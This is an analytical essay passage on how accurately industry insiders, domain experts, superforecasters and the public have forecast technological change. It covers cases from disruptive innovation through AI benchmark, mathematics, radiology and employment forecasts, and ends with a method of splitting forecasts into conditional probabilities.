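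If the theory is right, an insider who asks today's customers what they want will get honest answers (BlackBerry's customers did like keyboards) and still make a bad forecast.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked the theory in 2015 by asking 79 experts about the 77 examples in two of Christensen's books. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* describes the results, and Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the counts:

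| Part of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| The companies could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| They lost substantial market share as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The second row accounts for most of the bad result, since only 17 cases had that feature and so no more than 17 could have had all four. Seven did, which is not many more than the four or so expected by chance if the features were unrelated (77 × 0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62 ≈ 4.4).

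In 30 cases, the experts doubted that the established companies could have responded at all. Post office managers, for example, had little control over wages or prices and lacked the skills to build an email service. A company can see a change coming, as *The Washington Post* did, and still fail, so its failure doesn't prove that it forecast badly. One researcher told King and Baatartogtokh that weaker companies often make as much money as they can from a declining market, and that this is usually the right choice.

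The experts also described some failures of foresight. Printers who used photographic plates doubted that digital printing would ever be fast or good enough. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef partly because their own attempts to sell frozen beef had failed.

Christensen's supporters raised several objections. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School argues that the theory has more than four parts, that more than 40 articles had already tested it, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. Digitopoly calls the study's reading of the theory "very literal".

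Critics can fairly object to the small number of experts, since many cases must rest on one person's opinion. But the experts would have to be wrong about dozens of cases for it to be true that companies usually give customers more than they need. The sample also favoured Christensen, because he had chosen the examples. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, adds that 58% of the experts were academics and only 14% had worked in the industries, so few had past decisions of their own to defend.

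Christensen's forecasts also test an outsider's theory against insiders' knowledge. In the 1990s Christensen and Joseph Bower warned disk drive companies that they were ignoring 1.8-inch drives as they had ignored earlier small drives. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed in public, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks was right, because although the 1.8-inch drives sold for some years in Apple's iPod, computer makers stayed with larger ones. Christensen also wrongly predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging and that the iPhone would fail.

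Companies sometimes listen too closely to current customers, but nobody can tell from the theory alone when they are doing so. Seagate's managers and Marks gave similar reasons for ignoring a smaller drive, and only Marks was right.

### Specialists in politics and in the laboratory

Researchers have had to look outside technology for a direct comparison of specialists with other people. Philip Tetlock asked political and economic experts for forecasts over almost twenty years. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* summarises Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name. The experts, who had an average of twelve years of experience, rated the chances of three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. They barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a 33% chance, though they beat Berkeley undergraduates. They were no more accurate in their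 own area than in others.

Accuracy did depend on how the experts thought. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and people who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes forecast better, partly because they changed their minds more. After a surprise, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities implied, while hedgehogs revised theirs by only 19%.

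Tetlock's finding probably also applies to forecasts of whether governments will regulate a technology or how rivals will respond to it, since these depend on a few people's decisions. It applies less well to forecasts of what a machine will be able to do, because chips and batteries have improved along fairly steady trends, which government decisions don't follow. Tetlock's experts also studied politics or advised on it for a living, so they resemble industry analysts more than gas engineers.

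In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran a more controlled test. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys as fast as they could, under 18 arrangements. Some offered money, and others used methods such as comparing workers with their peers. They then showed 208 academic experts the results of three arrangements and asked them to forecast the other 15. PhD students, undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers made the same forecasts.

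The typical expert was wrong by 8% of the average score. Averaging all the experts' forecasts cut the error to 5%, lower than 96% of the individual experts' errors, and even averaging five experts helped a lot. Senior professors, people with more citations and people who had published on the method in question were no more accurate than their colleagues.

Non-experts did worse at predicting the exact scores, and the online workers did much worse. But every group was about equally good at predicting which arrangements would work better. The averaged ranking from the online workers had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

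Those workers, who did small online jobs for pay, were the practitioners in this experiment. They knew what would motivate people like them, but not how many key presses to expect. A teacher might likewise know that film is worse than a textbook for most lessons without knowing how many schools will own a projector in ten years. The analogy is limited because the experiment was short and nothing in it improved from year to year. The benefit of averaging is the finding most likely to carry over, since it depends only on different people making different mistakes.

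### Obstacles and tasks, pace and redesign

These cases suggest that practitioners are good at judging the obstacles to a technology and the tasks in their own work, but bad at judging how fast the technology will improve and how people will reorganise work around it. The table compares this claim with some of the clearest cases.

| Insiders | Obstacles and tasks | Pace and redesign | Does it fit? |
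|---|---|---|---|
| College academic officers, 2012–2014 | Increasingly doubted free courses, rightly | Expected their own online courses to spread much faster than they did | Yes |
| Most factory engineers, early 1890s | Right that a motor for every machine was expensive | Missed the gains from rearranging the factory | Yes |
| BlackBerry's leaders, 2007 | Right about what people who wrote a lot of email wanted | Publicly played down how much phones would change | Mostly |
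| Oberlin Smith, factory owner, 1895 | Right that power costs mattered little | Expected larger gains elsewhere | No |
| Kodak's staff, 1978 | Right that digital cameras were not yet a threat | Right that they would replace film in the 2000s | No |
| William Schwartz and other doctors, 1970 | Underestimated how hard diagnosis was to automate | Expected computers to take over too early | Half |
| Gas managers, 1878 | Wrong that electric light could never suit ordinary homes | Right, for a while, that gas would keep its customers | No |

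The part of the proposition about obstacles is best supported when the obstacle lies with customers or everyday working conditions, as it did for educators, who knew classrooms, and estate agents, who knew nervous buyers. The gas managers were judging an electrical problem outside their trade, and William Preece, who did know electricity, assumed the wrong kind of lamp. The doctors' mistake is harder to reconcile with the proposition because diagnosis was their own task.

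Insiders often misjudged the pace of change, in both directions. Offset printers and phone executives expected too little improvement, while doctors, bankers and college officers expected change too soon. No simple correction, such as halving every practitioner's timeline, would therefore fix their forecasts. Kodak's 1978 forecast and Gary Marks's view of small disk drives show that people who work closely with a technology can get its pace right. Both came from people at companies that made the product, who could follow its cost and quality from year to year.

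There is less evidence on redesign because few practitioners made dated forecasts about it. Smith, the clearest exception, ran a factory and could change its layout himself.

The proposition also leaves out prices, which newspaper publishers and record companies misjudged at great cost.

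## How have specialists' forecasts about AI turned out so far?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are easier to compare than those Wise studied, in which specialists and outsiders had answered different questions. Since 2022, researchers have asked specialists and superforecasters for probabilities on the same questions, each with a set date. Most of the questions resolved so far are about what AI systems can do. Fewer are about adoption, and most forecasts about jobs have not yet reached their dates.

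### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons and 89 superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded accuracy and good arguments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

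Four of those were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the Brier score that results from treating each outcome as a yes/no event.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Specialists' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 |
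| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 |

Both groups did badly, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The specialists did less badly on all four questions. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are not separate tests. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, and anyone who underestimated that kind of model was likely to get all four wrong.

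The climate questions make it harder to attribute the specialists' advantage to their knowledge of AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the specialists 600,000. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Tichy found the same optimism among the most specialised respondents to technology surveys.

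Over all 38 questions, the best and worst groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This fits Armstrong's view that a little knowledge improves forecasts but more adds almost nothing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that individual participants did not beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or a continuation of the trend. These simple forecasts did well partly because many questions were about rare disasters that did not happen. A no-change forecast would have missed all four AI results, so its good overall score is no reason to use it for AI. The study also found that accuracy on these short-term questions was almost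 unrelated to participants' beliefs about long-term risks, so it can't settle who is right about those risks.

### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The organisers recruited 339 experts, drawn from computer scientists who study AI, economists, staff of AI companies, and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. Some of the experts build AI and others study its effects for a living, but the organisers did not set out to recruit translators, nurses or call centre workers.

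In the first three surveys, the differences between the four groups, which included AI company staff and economists, were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less still. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The panel differed more from the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029.

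The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, has been widely quoted, but it is not the probability the experts gave to rapid progress. A panelist could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the others to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of the result after readers pointed this out.

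Few of the panel's questions have reached their dates, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts:

- In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so this was five correct answers, and a reader noted that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. Even so, the forecast for 2026 was too low as soon as the year began.
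- In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take a mathematician days. In September 2026 a model scored 97.6% on a revised version of the harder fourth tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The third example comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI can handle. It times human experts on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the panel's April 2026 survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That gain was already 84% of the increase the median expert had expected over more than eight months.

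The panelists have been changing their minds, though slowly. In both 2025 and 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's ratings hardly changed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

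In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts, but by spring 2026 they were giving earlier dates on some questions. They expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Their median date for AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all desk work was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The superforecasters may revise their beliefs more readily, as the better forecasters in Tetlock's study of political experts did.

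Some forecasts of AI capability have been fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected predictions for 2025 and compared them with the results. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group reports that the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. However, forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting five, and people who answer a survey like this probably follow the subject closely.

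### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey from that August and September in which 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

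| Deadline | Experts' median | Brier score if the answer is yes | Brier score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The mathematical results came within fourteen months. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed that every step was valid.

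As a forecast of capability, 10% by 2027 was far too low, but the organisers asked a narrower question. The answer is yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI, or people who testify to substantial AI help, found a solution. If people found it, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that nobody would likely have produced it otherwise.

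The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, discusses Alpöge's announcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it before it pays the prize. The institute's rules also require publication and then a wait of at least two years.

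The forecasting question refers to a report of a solution, not the award of a prize, so the organisers could interpret it strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, even a proof published in December 2026 could not count before December 2028, so the answer for 2027 would be no. The experts would then receive an excellent score of 0.01 for a forecast that was badly wrong about what AI could do. If the organisers accept a simpler statement from the institute before the deadline, the same forecast would score 0.81.

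Some panelists took the two-year rule into account. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave only 2% for 2027 because of it, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Many of the experts were probably thinking about the mathematics rather than the rule, because the median for 2027 would have been close to zero if they had all applied it as strictly as Mayland did. For 2030, it is impossible to tell how much of their doubt was about AI and how much was about the prize rules.

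In their written reasons, people with low forecasts said that these problems needed new concepts, and many doubted that language models could produce any. One mathematician contrasted the Olympiad, where gifted teenagers use known techniques for an afternoon, with problems that can take a whole career. Another specialist wrote that AI could apply known methods to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

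These were reasonable descriptions of the AI of 2025. The mathematicians knew how the problems differed from competition questions, but they were wrong about how quickly AI would progress from one to the other. There was also little warning. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been the week before. The proof came three months later, though the article may well have been right at the time.

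Generalists did no better than specialists. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was September 2031 for the next solution to a Millennium problem. For the Riemann hypothesis it was December 2059, though only 21 people had answered. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI to work alone and a journal to publish the result. In June 2026, its median forecast was still December 2035.

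The best forecast came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A competitor, OpenAI, produced a solution about two months after that period ended, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date. Panelists with high forecasts often cited his statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk.

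Trusting technology builders' forecasts in general would not have worked as well. By September 2026, the website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled, four of them missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its list can't be used to estimate a success rate. Hassabis, however, was talking about work already under way at his own company, much as George Pake of Xerox was when he described the office of 1995.

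### Virologists, programmers and forecasters on their own fields

Biosecurity experts also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, checked in April 2025, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it.

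The error matters because the experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. They treated that level as a future development, but AI had already reached it, or nearly had, when they made the forecast.

An AI model that answers questions about laboratory work well may still not help someone do it. In a trial published in February 2026, the research company Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. So the experts were wrong about the test but may have been right that laboratory skill is hard to pass on in words. Newer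 models might give a different result.

Programmers misjudged how AI would affect the speed of their own work. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the table shows how long people thought it would take with AI and how long it did take.

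| Who | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | 61 |
| Machine learning researchers, forecasting | 62 |
| Developers, forecasting | 76 |
| Developers, looking back afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers' forecasts were closer than those of either group of outside experts, but they wrongly predicted a speedup and still believed there had been one after finishing the work. They never saw the same task done both with and without AI, so Kahneman and Klein's condition of regular feedback was not met, even for people who had programmed for many years. The measurement was also imprecise, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%.

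METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group were about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though the results were consistent with a small slowdown in both groups. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers were leaving out tasks they did not want to do without AI. The developers' forecast of a 24% time saving may have been about a year too early, and people who concluded in 2025 that the slowdown would last were too pessimistic.

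Professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says this was probably true then, but he no longer believes that such models are the wrong tool for the job. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems, so he has an interest in their success. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its own test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining people and AI, which also suits the company's business of selling superforecasters' work.

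### Driverless taxis and AI at work

There has been less time to test forecasts of adoption. In late 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. The panel's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. Mayland expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, which is consistent with the share doubling every year. To reach 7.3% by 2027, the share would have to triple every year.

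Mayland attributes the gap to other panelists letting fast progress in AI raise their forecasts for cars, while he gave more weight to factories and city-by-city permission. If the share in 2027 is closer to 2% than to 7%, the experts will have been right about the technology but too optimistic about its spread.

The experts' forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours is only slightly above the recent trend. Economists who track its use estimated that it assisted with 4.1% of work hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. If that growth continues in a straight line, the share will reach about 17% at the end of 2030. The experts' number will be too low if AI spreads faster after a slow start, as electric motors and the internet did. But the panelists who answered in 2025 saw a baseline of only 2%, so to them 18% was a ninefold increase.

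Forecasts about new medicines show how obstacles outside the technology can affect adoption. The median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 1.6% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040, one of the few cases where they were much more optimistic than the experts. Several panelists with low forecasts pointed out that trials and approval take about ten years regardless of how a company finds the drug. That gives specialists good reason to doubt high forecasts for 2027, but a drug discovered in 2025 could easily be on sale by 2040.

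### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, although he added that it might take ten. His forecast was about AI's capability, and his advice to stop training radiologists assumed that their employment would fall as a result.

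Demand for radiologists has remained strong since 2016, when Hinton advised against training more of them. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Average pay had risen by 48% in ten years, to about $520,000, and vacancies were near a record high. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

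By then, American regulators had approved hundreds of AI programs for reading scans, so a lack of products can't explain the result. Most of the programs detect one condition in one kind of scan, and hospitals usually keep a doctor responsible for the final report. A study of three hospitals also found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their working time reading scans, and the rest on things like talking to other doctors and supervising trainees. Meanwhile, doctors ordered more scans, so the total amount of work grew while machines took over part of it, as had happened with bank tellers.

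Hinton was also too early on capability, though by less. On a test of 50 difficult cases in September 2025, experienced radiologists got 83% right and GPT-5 got 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above trainee radiologists' 45%, and newer models have probably come closer to the experienced radiologists' score. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

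Radiologists mostly expected their work to change rather than disappear. In a 2019 survey of 1,041 radiologists and trainees, mostly in Europe, 38% feared that AI would replace them. About four in five expected it to change their profession significantly within ten years, most often by serving as a second reader that checks scans alongside a doctor. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, predicted that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't.

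Doctors who knew more about AI were less afraid of being replaced. This could mean that people who understood both the job and the machines made the best forecasts, or just that doctors who liked computers were less afraid of them. So far the radiologists' forecasts about jobs have been much more accurate than Hinton's. But Hinton's outer limit of ten years ended only in late 2026, and jobs can disappear long after the machines arrive, as many bank tellers' jobs did.

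### Workers and employers on jobs

Most forecasts about AI and employment are too recent to assess. In July 2026, Jonathan Hartley and colleagues reported that the workers they surveyed put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. That period ends in mid-2028.

The number is very high by ordinary standards. If it were right for American workers as a whole, about 32 million people would lose their jobs to AI in two years. Employers in the United States now lay off or dismiss about 40 million people every two years for all reasons, counting some more than once. Workers do know something about their own risk. The economist Melvin Stephens found in 2004 that older Americans who thought they were more likely to lose their jobs did lose them more often. Workers may therefore judge their own risk relative to others' well but the total number of job losses poorly.

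Employers expect much smaller changes. In early 2026 Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees in a companion survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

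Hartley's workers and these employees could both be right, because many people can lose jobs while employers create slightly more new ones. But the employees and the executives disagree about the total number of jobs. Executives decide how many people to hire, so they know more about the next year's plans, but they may know less about what customers will want if AI makes a service cheaper.

Economists' forecasts have also been fairly modest. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, excluding growth from using more equipment. The economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave forecasts close to those of the computer scientists and company staff, and the panel as a whole expected much more change than Acemoglu did.

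The panel has made one forecast about jobs that researchers can check soon. At the end of 2025, people with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10% by then. Some panelists blamed AI for the fall, and others blamed the economy.

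Economists were divided in the same way about young workers in general. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. That autumn, a Yale group led by Martha Gimbel found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings could be correct, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. An overall forecast of "little change" could therefore be accurate for years and still be bad advice for a student choosing one of those occupations.

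## How much weight should a sector expert's view of AI get?

A student thinking of becoming a radiologist may hear different forecasts about AI from a radiologist, an AI company and a superforecaster. The radiologist knows the job, the company knows the technology, and the superforecaster has the best measured record. The student could trust one of them, or she could split her question into parts and ask each of them only about the part they know.

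### Trusting one group

Some evidence supports trusting people who know the subject. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments held during the pandemic. In spring 2020, 86 teams of social scientists made monthly predictions for the next year about measures of American life such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. A second round that autumn had 120 teams. Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

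The advantage was tiny, though. Publications on the topic explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and experience of forecasting tournaments explained about 1%. On average, the social scientists did no better than 802 members of the public who saw the same data. In the first round, they clearly beat three simple statistical rules on only one of the twelve measures. About 80% of the social scientists had no forecasting experience, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*. Someone choosing between two sector experts should still prefer the one who has studied the exact question to the one who sounds more confident.

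Specialists can be too optimistic about their own specialty. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers estimated the probability that other scientists could repeat published experiments. They gave a probability of 75% or more in 63% of forecasts about their own area, compared with 51% of other forecasts. Their Brier score was worse in their own area (0.61 against 0.52), though that difference could be due to chance. Answering 50% every time would have scored better than either set of forecasts.

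Practitioners did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where people predicted how well different ways of encouraging Americans to wear masks would work. Practitioners and academics were about equally accurate, and both made smaller errors than other forecasters. But they were predicting how people would respond to a message, which is closer to a practitioner's daily experience than predicting the future of a technology.

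AI companies know about new models before anyone else, so their statements about work already under way, such as Demis Hassabis's statement about a Millennium problem, can be very informative. However, developers often expect even their own products too soon. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services in 2021, but Argo AI, the company developing the driving system, shut down in 2022.

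Technical experts can also underestimate progress. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against the actual costs in 2019. Statistical models came closer than the experts, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology.

Forecasters with a measured record have practice that most insiders lack. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of COVID-19 predictions, mentions practised non-experts on Metaculus who seem to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several questions. *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that such forecasts are useful to governments even if they are only somewhat more accurate than experts'. However, nobody has a measured record of forecasting AI's effect on jobs over ten years, and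 superforecasters in 2022 predicted AI's capabilities less accurately than the specialists did.

### Splitting the question

The last option is to divide the forecast into parts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society. A similar split works for a single occupation. The example below uses invented numbers to forecast whether AI will reduce the number of people who handle home insurance claims.

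| Part of the question | Invented probability | Who can best inform it |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030, AI can settle ordinary claims as accurately as an experienced handler | 0.9 | AI builders, and forecasters with a record on AI |
| If it can, insurers use it for most of those claims by the end of 2032 | 0.4 | Claims handlers, insurance managers and regulators |
| If they do, the number of handlers falls by at least a fifth by the end of 2034 | 0.3 | Managers who plan staffing, and economists who study employment |

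The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108, or about 11%.

Suppose a claims handler agrees with the estimates of 0.4 for adoption and 0.3 for job losses, but gives AI only a 0.3 chance of learning the job by 2030. Her forecast is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 3.6%. An engineer at an AI company agrees with the estimate of 0.9 for AI learning the job, but puts adoption at 0.9 and job losses at 0.8. His forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 64.8%. Her forecast is much closer to 11% than his, even though only she misjudged AI. But if AI does learn the job by 2030, she will have to raise her forecast to 12%, while someone who began with 10.8% will barely have to change theirs.

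A sector expert's view therefore deserves the most weight on adoption and much less on when AI will be good enough to do the job. Practitioners can still help define what "can do the job" means. *GDPval* (2025), a test developed by OpenAI, uses at least 30 tasks from each of 44 occupations, based on real work by experienced people. A model's developers may have a good idea of how the next version will score, but a claims handler is more likely to notice that the test leaves out dealing with angry customers.

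Energy researchers have some evidence that asking experts about what they know works better than asking them for a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from 2024 in which engineers rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the history of similar technologies to turn those ratings into cost forecasts. For solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%, although wide ranges make overlap more likely.

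*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Respondents separately forecast how far AI would advance and what would happen to the whole American economy if it advanced rapidly. The median respondent in every group expected substantial AI advances by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%.

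*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) might lead one to expect a larger divide than that. It attributes the huge range of published growth forecasts largely to a disagreement about capability. AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and most economists do not.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can also show where people disagree. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, split the question of whether relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve. Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed about which developments would help, but the optimists expected larger defence contracts for big technology companies. A crowd of forecasters sided with the pessimists on that point. The two camps then had a specific disagreement to discuss and a number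 they could check later.

### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone asks the claims handler whether insurers will use AI for most claims by 2032, without telling her to assume that it works. She multiplies her 0.3 probability that it works by her 0.4 probability that insurers will use it if it does, and answers 0.12. Putting 0.12 into the table gives 0.9 × 0.12 × 0.3, or about 3%. Her doubts about whether AI will work have lowered the result, even though the table already has a separate number for capability.

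A subtler problem arises when the same cause affects several steps. AI might only just reach the standard, or it might go far beyond it:

| AI's ability in 2030 | Chance | Adoption | Job losses if insurers adopt it | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not good enough | 0.10 | – | – | 0 |
| Just good enough | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Far better than people | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.135 |

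Across the two rows where AI works, adoption averages 0.4 and job losses average 0.3, as in the first example. Yet the total is 0.144 instead of 0.108, because insurers are more likely to adopt AI in the case where adoption leads to more job losses. Experts who each answer only one part can easily miss this connection.

The 11% also covers only one route to job losses. If the occupation has a 5% chance of shrinking for some other reason when insurers don't adopt AI, the total rises to 14% (0.108 + 0.64 × 0.05). Adding steps can also create false pessimism or false comfort. Ten steps that each seem 80% likely have a combined chance of only 11%, so a person who wants a low number can get one by listing enough steps.

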